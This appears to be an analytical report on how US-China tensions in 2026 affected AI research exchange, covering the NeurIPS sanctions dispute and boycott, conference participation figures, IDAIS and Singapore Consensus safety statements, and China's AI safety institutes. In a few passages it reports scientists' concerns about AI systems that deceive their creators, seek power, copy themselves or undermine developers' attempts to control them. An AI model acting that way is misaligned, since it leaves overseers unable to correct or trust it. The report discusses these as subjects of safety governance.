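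The corrected text was still unclear. In a copy of NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) saved on 13 April, the section on institutional eligibility is a single line referring authors to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) links to the SDN list and to Australia's sanctions list, because the main venue is in Sydney. A cautious lawyer at a Chinese company could still have told its researchers to wait.

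### Earlier disputes at the IEEE

A similar dispute occurred in 2019 at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineering society that publishes many of the field's journals. In May, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the CCF suspended contact with the IEEE's Communications Society. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified what the rule covered.

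In both cases an American organisation interpreted a legal restriction too broadly, Chinese scientists objected, and the organisation backed down within days. The IEEE was at least reacting to a new government decision, whereas the companies covered by the NeurIPS clause had been on government lists for years.

An earlier OFAC decision casts some doubt on whether peer review should count as a forbidden service. According to The Transmitter, OFAC had decided that American journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, but it reversed this in 2004, which allowed the IEEE to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The reversal concerned countries, and the law for organisations on the SDN list may be stricter. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have said whether it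 had asked OFAC for exemptions.

Some researchers wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction. Holding the conference in Sydney does not achieve this, because American sanctions law applies to a California foundation wherever its conference takes place.

### Did Chinese scientists stay away from NeurIPS?

The best measure of the boycott would be how many papers Chinese researchers submitted in 2026 compared with 2025. The submission deadline was 6 May, according to the NeurIPS call for papers, so authors had almost six weeks after the apology to decide whether to submit. NeurIPS sent out acceptances on 24 September but does not appear to have published its 2026 totals or any breakdown by country. There will be no attendance figures until the conference opens on 6 December.

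The 2025 figures are a high baseline for Chinese participation. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 submissions that year. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers for AI World, a project that maps AI research. Cheung cites their analysis as showing that China had overtaken the United States and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. The 2026 total, when it appears, would be weak evidence of the boycott's effect on its own, because submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025 and growth elsewhere could hide a Chinese decline.

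The evidence so far consists of individual accounts. Cheung reported that some Chinese scientists had rejected invitations to help oversee the reviewing. Caixin's digest, which calls for some caution because it made a mistake about the lists, names two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who turned down senior roles. It also names Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020.

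A researcher at a Chinese university told Cheung he was unsure whether to submit, partly because his collaborators worked for different institutions with different constraints. Another Chinese scientist, who had been an area chair (a senior reviewer) at NeurIPS, said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that people in China would consider a submission "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers.

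This is a chilling effect, since submitting was lawful in both countries but these scientists feared consequences at home. Their accounts date from April, soon after the dispute began, and some may have changed their minds by May.

Other signs suggest that the break was incomplete. NeurIPS lists Yisen Wang of Peking University among its tutorial chairs, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group among the chairs of its evaluations and datasets track. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist on the organising committee, used the dispute to argue for a fairer system of academic evaluation, writing that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

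Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. According to a review of past programmes in NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 Is Held Across Three Continents for the First Time* (2026), no serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or institute had given an invited talk at the main venue before. Liu's scheduled talk shows that a prominent scientist at a Beijing institution could accept such an invitation in the year of the boycott, but it is weaker evidence about the position of doctoral students who need travel grants.

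### What the other conferences can tell us

Chinese researchers took part in large numbers in the other major AI conferences of 2026. Because of the deadlines, their participation is weaker evidence that politics had not deterred them than some reports suggested.

| Conference | Deadline for papers | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | May 2025 | More papers than the United States |
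| ICLR 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Reportedly over half of accepted papers |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | First authors of 2,446 papers, against 1,675 for the United States |
| IJCAI 2026 | January 2026 | Over 4,000 submissions, more than 60% of the total |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | No figures yet |

Authors submitted their papers to the other three 2026 conferences before the NeurIPS handbook came out, so the numbers cannot measure the boycott. They can still provide some evidence about rhetoric, because these authors wrote and submitted their papers after the "AI War" advertisement, the AI Action Plan and Anthropic's remark about adversarial nations.

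Papers from China make up a very large share of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), though estimates differ. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the share of papers with contributors in mainland China and Hong Kong at over half. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* puts the Chinese share at about 40%, based on 5,000 papers from Chinese institutions. Since 5,000 would be 93% of all accepted papers, SuanNi must have counted papers once for each contributing institution.

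besthub.dev's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* credits Huawei with 114 of the ICLR papers, which gives some idea of how much research the broad NeurIPS rule would have shut out from one company.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 6,341 papers. NetEase's *ICML 2026 Panorama Report* (2026) describes it as the first at which China was ahead of the United States. The United States still led among the 536 papers that reviewers picked out as especially good, with 172 first authors to China's 154.

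Other publishers saw similar growth. The director of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, told Cheung that authors based in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. These numbers don't support the idea that several years of hostile rhetoric made Chinese scientists reluctant to send their work to Western venues. Rhetoric may still have slowed the growth, however, and sending a paper to a conference requires much less trust than writing one with an American. Joint papers have been declining for years.

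### IJCAI, a lower ranking and refused visas

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. The CCF had lowered it from A to B in its catalogue, so a paper there counts for less toward a Chinese academic's promotion. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 in Review* reported that Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, of which the conference accepted 541. Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate how much the CCF's rankings influence where scientists submit.

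That is encouraging for NeurIPS, which the federation had threatened to remove from its catalogue. The federation may never have carried out the threat, since a Shanghai Jiao Tong University copy of the catalogue still shows NeurIPS in category A with its May 2026 deadline, though the copy is undated. But the two situations differ. Publishing in a category B conference still earns some credit, and because a lower ranking carries no political message, nobody at a Chinese university would have risked looking disloyal by submitting to IJCAI. Some authors may also have finished their papers before they heard about the change.

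Of those registered for IJCAI in Bremen, 669 were from China, about 26% of the total and two more than from Germany. Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls than one would expect from the registrations. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said this was in large part because strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applications. He gave no count of refusals, and IJCAI had not checked how many registered participants turned up.

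These were decisions about entry to Germany, and there is no sign that American rhetoric about AI influenced them. They still hindered the exchange of research. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings whether or not their authors travel, but authors who stay at home cannot answer questions at a poster or meet future collaborators in person. The organisers are considering changes to the 2027 programme, in Kyoto, that would help more Chinese participants attend.

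Visa problems also affect American venues. Cheung's American interviewees mentioned restrictions on Chinese scientists and the legacy of the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration started to counter economic espionage but which ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The organisers are holding NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so an author who is refused a visa by one country can at least apply to another.

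### Rules, retaliation and the rhetoric behind them

The sequence of events suggests that the broader sanctions rule prompted the boycott. Chinese scientists and their societies tolerated the older rule about the SDN list but objected to the broader one within two days. The CCF objected that NeurIPS had barred particular institutions, and CAST objected to excluding people on the basis of a unilateral American sanctions list. Neither body mentioned American speeches about winning the AI race in its statement.

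After 27 March, though, the American restriction was back to what it had been, while CAST's measures remained. If Chinese researchers stay away from Sydney because they lack travel grants or fear looking disloyal, their absence is therefore mainly an effect of Chinese retaliation. The NeurIPS organisers provoked that retaliation but could not end it by apologising.

The effect of earlier rhetoric is harder to determine. It may have made the apology less believable, since Chinese scientists who had heard for years that their country must lose would readily see a wrong link as deliberate exclusion rather than a lawyer's misunderstanding. Cheung found that the ban, even after its reversal, had left Chinese scientists worried that others could exclude them from international platforms at a moment's notice. But they did not need rhetoric to reach this conclusion. The United States had put hundreds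 of Chinese companies and universities on trade blacklists, as Baptista noted, and the Huawei dispute had produced much the same reaction in 2019, well before the AI race became a common theme in American politics.

CAST also had a practical reason to persist, because it wanted to build up Chinese conferences and stood to benefit from the embarrassment of the leading foreign one. In the two weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make them more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of them. CAST had said from the start that it would redirect the travel money to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars.

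Rhetoric could also have made American lawyers and academics more cautious than the law requires. NeurIPS has not explained the miscommunication in enough detail to show whether this happened. A computer scientist at an American public university told Cheung that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and that he was careful in dealing with Chinese counterparts for fear of unwanted scrutiny. Ren Mengye of New York University, who had been communications chair of NeurIPS the year before, said people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. These scientists have reason to fear scrutiny because of the China Initiative, not only because of rhetoric.

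### Safety papers and workshops

There are no separate published figures for safety research at NeurIPS, so nobody can yet say whether the conference lost any Chinese papers on alignment or evaluation because of the dispute. The CCF and CAST made no exception for safety research, so students with papers on topics such as jailbreaks lost the same travel grants as students in other areas, such as image generation.

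Researchers often present early results at workshops, the smaller meetings at the end of the conference. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102, compared with 63 in 2025. It had more rooms to fill because it had three venues. It did not report the organisers' countries or how many proposals concerned safety. The increase rules out a general collapse of interest, but Chinese organisers could have withdrawn without visibly reducing it.

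Visa delays are a particular problem for workshops because they accept papers late. NeurIPS warns that authors who wait for an acceptance before applying for a visa will very likely not get a visa decision in time. It advises them to buy a registration and apply early. Without a grant from CAST, a Chinese student would have to find the registration fee elsewhere before knowing whether their paper had been accepted.

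Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan is to speak on the main programme in Sydney on 9 December about aligning AI agents with human values. Chinese researchers who stay at home can still read most of the work, since authors in this field usually post their papers online. But they will miss the discussion at the conference, where Western safety researchers could have heard their objections.

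## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Three weeks after China's main scientific association stopped funding trips to NeurIPS, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the country's best-known computer scientists, were in London to sign a statement on AI safety with Western colleagues. Yao, of Tsinghua University, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Zhang, now also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the search company Baidu. Both helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Singaporean government has held similar meetings since 2025, with many of the same people.

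Researchers from American companies that call China an adversary have attended both series. Attendance is voluntary, so it is a reasonable place to look for evidence that hostile rhetoric keeps scientists apart.

### The five IDAIS meetings

The other founders of IDAIS were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who also won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings. According to IDAIS, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This makes it harder to dismiss the statements as advertising for American companies, although people who work for AI companies in both countries have signed some of them.

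| Meeting | Place or partner | What the statement asked for | Signers based in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Red lines that no AI system may cross | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research funds | 11 of 31 |
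| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests and monitoring for deceptive AI, red lines that others can verify | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the Royal Society | Defences against cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Yao, Zhang and others |

The numbers come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Another IDAIS page lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signer, which would bring the number of signers based in China to 12.

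The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The scientists presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who, according to IDAIS, were enthusiastic.

The Venice statement was more detailed. Gardels prints its three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. Models below an "early-warning threshold" of ability would need only limited testing. Above it, a developer would submit a safety case, an argument that the design keeps the probability of harm low. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. An international body would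 bring the national authorities together. The scientists also wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to fund independent research on safety and verification, eventually with a sum equal to a third of spending on AI research and development. Some of this money would go towards ways for countries to check each other's claims about their AI.

In Shanghai, the scientists focused on misalignment, citing growing evidence that some existing systems can and do undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They wanted governments to require safety tests, and monitoring before and after release. The White House published its plan for winning a race to global dominance the same month. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the statement about six weeks before his employer wrote of "adversarial nations like China". Another signatory was Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of the China Academy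 of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body.

IDAIS has never met in the United States. The organisers may have chosen the venues for ordinary reasons, such as a partner offering a building, but Beijing has also told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. We therefore can't infer from the meetings whether Chinese scientists would still attend one there.

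### From deceptive AI to hackers

The main danger described in the Shanghai statement was an AI system that deceives the people who built it, while the London statement nine months later focused on criminals or terrorists who use AI to shut down a hospital or design a pathogen. Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Wide-Ranging Harm to Society* (2026) reproduces the London statement in English and Chinese. The London signers expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would acquire some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed.

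They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability in AI models that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Delay mattered most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after its release. For biology, they asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous knowledge out of their training data.

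The change of subject has a good scientific explanation. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners that April. Two days before the London meeting, two British ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise. Cyberattacks and weapons had also been among the Beijing red lines, so the subject was not new to the group.

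The choice of non-state actors as the attackers is probably political, since Washington and Beijing can agree to oppose criminals and terrorists. The English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese text defines them as those acting without a government's authorisation. Both definitions exclude hacking by states, which the two governments regularly accuse each other of.

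People in other US-Chinese dialogues settled on the same subjects. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, describes AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as concerns the two countries share. The governments reached a similar position in September 2026, when they discussed an alert system for AI incidents. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts saw cybersecurity as a possible area for cooperation even as Americans accused Chinese companies of theft.

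Misalignment does not seem to have become too sensitive to mention. The London statement ends with a warning about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems, and Chinese and American researchers discussed that danger at length at the Singapore meeting a month later. The signers probably shifted their focus to hackers because of what had happened that spring, and left out state hackers because they wanted both governments to listen.

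The recommendations also differ slightly between the two versions of the London statement. In English, the scientists recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they recommend that states commit to working together to prevent these threats. An American official could follow the English recommendation through domestic work alone, but the Chinese one requires cooperation. The stakes are also given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The mismatched figures look like a translation error. The difference over cooperation could be one too, but it matters more because a Chinese reader would think the Western signers had asked for more than they did.

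### What a missing meeting can show

IDAIS met twice in 2024 and once in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. This drop is very weak evidence that harsher rhetoric was damaging the dialogue.

If meetings normally occur independently at an average rate of two a year, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* meetings in a year as 2ᵏe⁻²/*k*!. The chance of no meeting is 13.5%, and the chance of exactly one is 27.1%. About 41% of years would therefore have one meeting or none, even with no change in the average rate.

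A longer decline would be stronger evidence. If IDAIS met once a year from now on, it would take six years for the chance of so few meetings to fall below 5%, the usual standard for ruling out luck. Two years in a row without a meeting would be more convincing, since the chance of that is 1.8%.

The model is crude. It treats the meetings as random events, but organisers plan them months ahead around funding and schedules. It also assumes that two a year is normal, based on 2024 alone. Still, five meetings are too few to learn much from, even with a more realistic model.

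The list of signatories is slightly more informative than the number of meetings. Slightly more people based in China signed in Shanghai than in Venice, although a meeting in China is easier for them to attend. The fifth meeting took place in early 2026 as planned, despite the distillation accusations in February and the NeurIPS boycott in March.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The participants' institutions included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One participant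 worked for Scale AI, whose chief executive had used the phrase "AI War" in an advertisement three months earlier. Another came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was on the American Entity List.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, included people from 13 countries. Its report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists considerably more people from Chinese companies.

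| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organising committee members from Chinese organisations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| People listed under Tsinghua | 8 | 3 |
| People listed under the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | None |
| Large Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Chinese government research body | None | CAICT |
| Leading American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
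| American government testing centre | Absent | Absent |

About 15 people from Chinese organisations contributed in 2025 and just over 20 in 2026. The increase came in a year of accusations and boycotts. Anthropic published its paper on keeping China behind on 14 May 2026, and four days later two Anthropic researchers, Gabriel Nicholas and Matthew Jagielski, attended a meeting with people from Alibaba and Huawei. Anthropic later said that operators affiliated with Alibaba were harvesting Claude's outputs at the time. Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused in March to review for NeurIPS, also contributed.

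This counts against the idea that adversarial framing by a company makes its scientists unwelcome. It does not show that the framing did no harm, because everyone took part in an individual capacity and the host was neutral. Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to come. The 2026 meeting had added a second subject, managing the risks of AI agents, which businesses were hesitating to adopt because they doubted that agents were reliable or secure.

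No American federal agency, including the government's testing centre, is listed as a contributor in either year. The British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes took part both times. American officials could have discussed evaluation methods with Chinese scientists in Singapore, with others present.

### What the Consensus says about sharing

Both editions argue that developers would benefit from sharing some research and information widely, even with competitors. Tegmark and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest". Their examples are some verification methods, risk-management standards, risk evaluations and risk thresholds, which are the measured levels of danger at which a developer must act. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards because an accident harms everyone.

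The Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for this argument, but they were more cautious about evaluations. It qualifies its claim with the word "certain" but does not say which evaluations are safe to share.

The 2026 edition is more cautious than the 2025 edition, but also more ambitious. Casper and Mindermann limit the area of mutual interest with the phrase "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", an understandable caveat in a year of disputes over distillation. But they also address governments more directly. They write that it is in the interest of the leaders of the main AI powers, who were due to meet that year, to agree on sharing information and research. They want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and shared filters for keeping weapons-related material out of training data.

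Some of the text was uncomfortable for the Chinese companies involved. It describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove and calls for developers to test before release what such a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. Alibaba releases many open-weight models. Its employee's contribution does not commit the company to anything, but the Chinese participants evidently did not insist on leaving out points that were uncomfortable for their employers.

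Western researchers did most of the drafting in 2025. None of the five writing coordinators came from a Chinese organisation, and most of the research agendas they drew on were Western, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. In 2026 one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. An exchange is still useful when one side writes and the other comments, but joint drafting is better evidence that knowledge is moving in both directions.

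### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned this scientific review after the 2023 Bletchley summit. When the first edition came out in January 2025, ACS's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* described a Chinese expert's contribution as a rare collaboration with Western counterparts.

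The International AI Safety Report published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, which had backed the first edition. Many American academics contributed despite their government's absence. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies.

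The US government, which did most of the talking about an AI race, was the one that stayed away. This fits poorly with the view that hostility mainly drives out the Chinese side. But Washington was also turning against international AI governance in general, so its absence may have had nothing to do with China.

### How small is the circle?

The lists of signers partly support the obvious criticism that the same few people sign all these texts. Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. If Zhang did sign in Venice, seven of them signed all four: the founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signers had signed before. But about half of the 58 signed only once, so the group has a stable core and a good deal of turnover around it.

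The groups behind these statements also overlap. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's 2026 steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement. Gleave, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, all signed IDAIS statements and are among the initial names on the list of individual signatories to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate campaign. Three documents signed by Bengio, Russell and Yao are therefore much weaker evidence of wide agreement than three documents signed by different people would be.

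The argument for a small group is that people listen to its members because of their standing. Nathan Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. He argued that companies and security officials had taken over the direction of AI, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside could correct this. Not all the signatories were disinterested, since the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. But IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, which few unknown researchers could have arranged.

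The signers' eminence also limits what the meetings can show about chilling effects. A Turing Award winner who runs a college at Tsinghua risks little by signing a statement with Americans, while a doctoral student who wants a job at a state laboratory may risk much more. Only a few of the signers were junior, and one of those, Chen Xin, was studying in Zurich. Rhetoric could have frightened off many younger researchers without changing the lists of signers.

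### What followed the signatures

In SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers of the Singapore meeting say they hope the document will encourage international research collaboration.

In March 2026, the month of the NeurIPS boycott, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence, where they held a joint seminar on AI safety with Andrew Yao and other experts, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Singapore that year, leading AI developers supplied material on how they keep agents safe, which was turned into a companion report with ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Companies that describe their own practices in a common document share more than they would by only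 signing a statement, though they choose what to describe.

Joint experiments are harder to find. China took part in a regional exercise in which people tried to make AI models misbehave, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account from the Singaporean government's side. The closest thing to a model for joint research is a test that the safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea report in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They evaluated whether AI agents can do routine office tasks without leaking confidential data. An American and a Chinese team could run the same kind of test with little danger to either country, but no joint statement appears to have led to one. The lack of an obvious Chinese partner no longer explains this, since China's counterpart to these institutes, CnAISDA, has existed since early 2025.

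The Venice proposal for research funds has also produced very little. No existing fund is close to a third of the world's spending on AI research.

The statements may have had more influence on policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that unofficial dialogues, including those at Ditchley and in Beijing, informed later official negotiations. That is plausible, since the scientists spoke directly to officials, but it is hard to check. The best-known agreement of the period was on human control over nuclear weapons, which was not one of the Beijing red lines.

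The statements may also have influenced a company's behaviour. Four months after the London signers asked for delays before the release of open-weight models with strong hacking abilities, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The company's Tang Jie had signed the Venice statement, so the idea was known there. But Z.ai had other reasons for caution, and it has not credited any statement for the delay.

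Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Gardels says Pugwash influenced, came six years after the first conference in 1957. By that standard, it is too early to call the AI statements a failure. The comparison gives less reason for patience about joint research, because two laboratories that want to test the same open-weight model and compare results need little more than their lawyers' consent and don't have to wait for governments, as a treaty does.

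## China's AI safety institutes and their contact with foreign researchers

An American laboratory that wanted to run such a test with a Chinese partner would first have to decide whom to ask. CnAISDA is the obvious choice because it is China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but it is a network with almost no resources of its own. The people who could run a test work for its member institutions, and some of them have foreign contacts they made independently of CnAISDA.

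### How CnAISDA came about

The Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, traces the idea of a Chinese institute to Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's invitation to China caused a good deal of controversy. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit, and some well-connected Chinese scientists and policy experts began to want one too. At a conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments by the physicist Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety among their goals for the next five years.

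Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Nearly all the groups eventually joined CnAISDA, whose eight founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the government research body. The most surprising member is a centre under the industry ministry that also coordinates China's semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development rather than safety. The network's name also includes both aims, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

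CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. That June, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions.

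Its official standing was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency publicly said the same, the first official to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

This history gives some support to critics of adversarial language, because the channel grew out of an invitation to China. Singer and colleagues believe Beijing backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI. China's inclusion at Bletchley had shown that it could, which gave Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks an argument their government would listen to.

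### Who does the research

| Body | What it is | Safety work it has published |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing consultancy | Yearly reports on AI safety in China, an English newsletter, a platform that monitors the risks of leading models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-supported laboratory that trains its own models | OpenCompass, a large testing framework; a risk framework written with Concordia; tests of 18 models |
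| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi's institute, which acts as a safety institute for the city | ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests for risks including loss of control |
| CAICT | Research body under the industry ministry | Safety tests of Chinese companies' models, and a set of voluntary company commitments |

Concordia is the easiest of these for foreigners to follow because it writes regularly in English. It is not a government body and does not speak for one, but much of what outsiders know about Chinese safety work comes through it. It is also an interested party, since it organises forums at the conferences it reports on and helped write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework.

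That framework, published in July 2025, resembles those of Western developers. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception by a model, and models that copy themselves. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models against these thresholds. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had earlier proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

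In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues that Shanghai is building the means to test advanced models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work on which risks to test for and how to govern them. Because the Shanghai laboratory trains large models itself, its staff understand how training affects a model's behaviour. But training models also makes it a competitor of the companies it might assess, and Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand their models before release. In that respect, China still has no independent tester equivalent to the British institute.

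### From one Shanghai conference to the next

Foreign researchers are most likely to meet all these bodies at once at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2025 conference opened days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. CnAISDA ran a three-hour session there, the first time a main session had focused on safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson spoke. The head of CAICT warned that AI could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

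CnAISDA also released a new version of the voluntary commitments there. The number of signatory companies rose from 17 to 22, and they now promised to take part in global dialogues on safety and to exchange methods of assessing risk. Concordia AI found that the companies' published accounts of how they carry out the commitments were rather generic.

Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance across the conference, up from 15 the year before. In the same week as the race plan, it also organised a workshop on AI emergencies with Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

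American companies were much less visible. Triolo acknowledged the gap left by absent Americans at the 2025 conference, according to *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*, Briefly's machine-written summary of a WIRED article. Some prominent Americans attended in a personal capacity, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The companies' absence predates most of the rhetoric discussed here. Before the 2023 conference, Qu's *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* reported that OpenAI would not attend and that the number of American sponsors had fallen since 2019.

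Later in 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critic of the race narrative, launched the research network AIR Net. It belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations connected with China's Belt and Road programme. According to AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), 22 of its 30 expert members work in mainland China or Hong Kong. The others include people in Germany, Brazil and Russia, but nobody from an American university. In its founding statement of principles, AIR Net asks researchers to be neutral and to think about the long term. Joint reports are still an aim.

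The 2026 conference had far more political weight because Xi Jinping attended for the first time and gave the main speech. Official figures suggest a much wider foreign presence than in 2025, but the two years' figures are hard to compare. The 2025 conference had over 1,500 guests from more than 30 countries and regions, according to the Belt and Road Portal (2025). For 2026, China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) gives 102 "countries and international organizations". Before the 2026 conference opened, officials expected about 1,400 guests, slightly fewer than in 2025.

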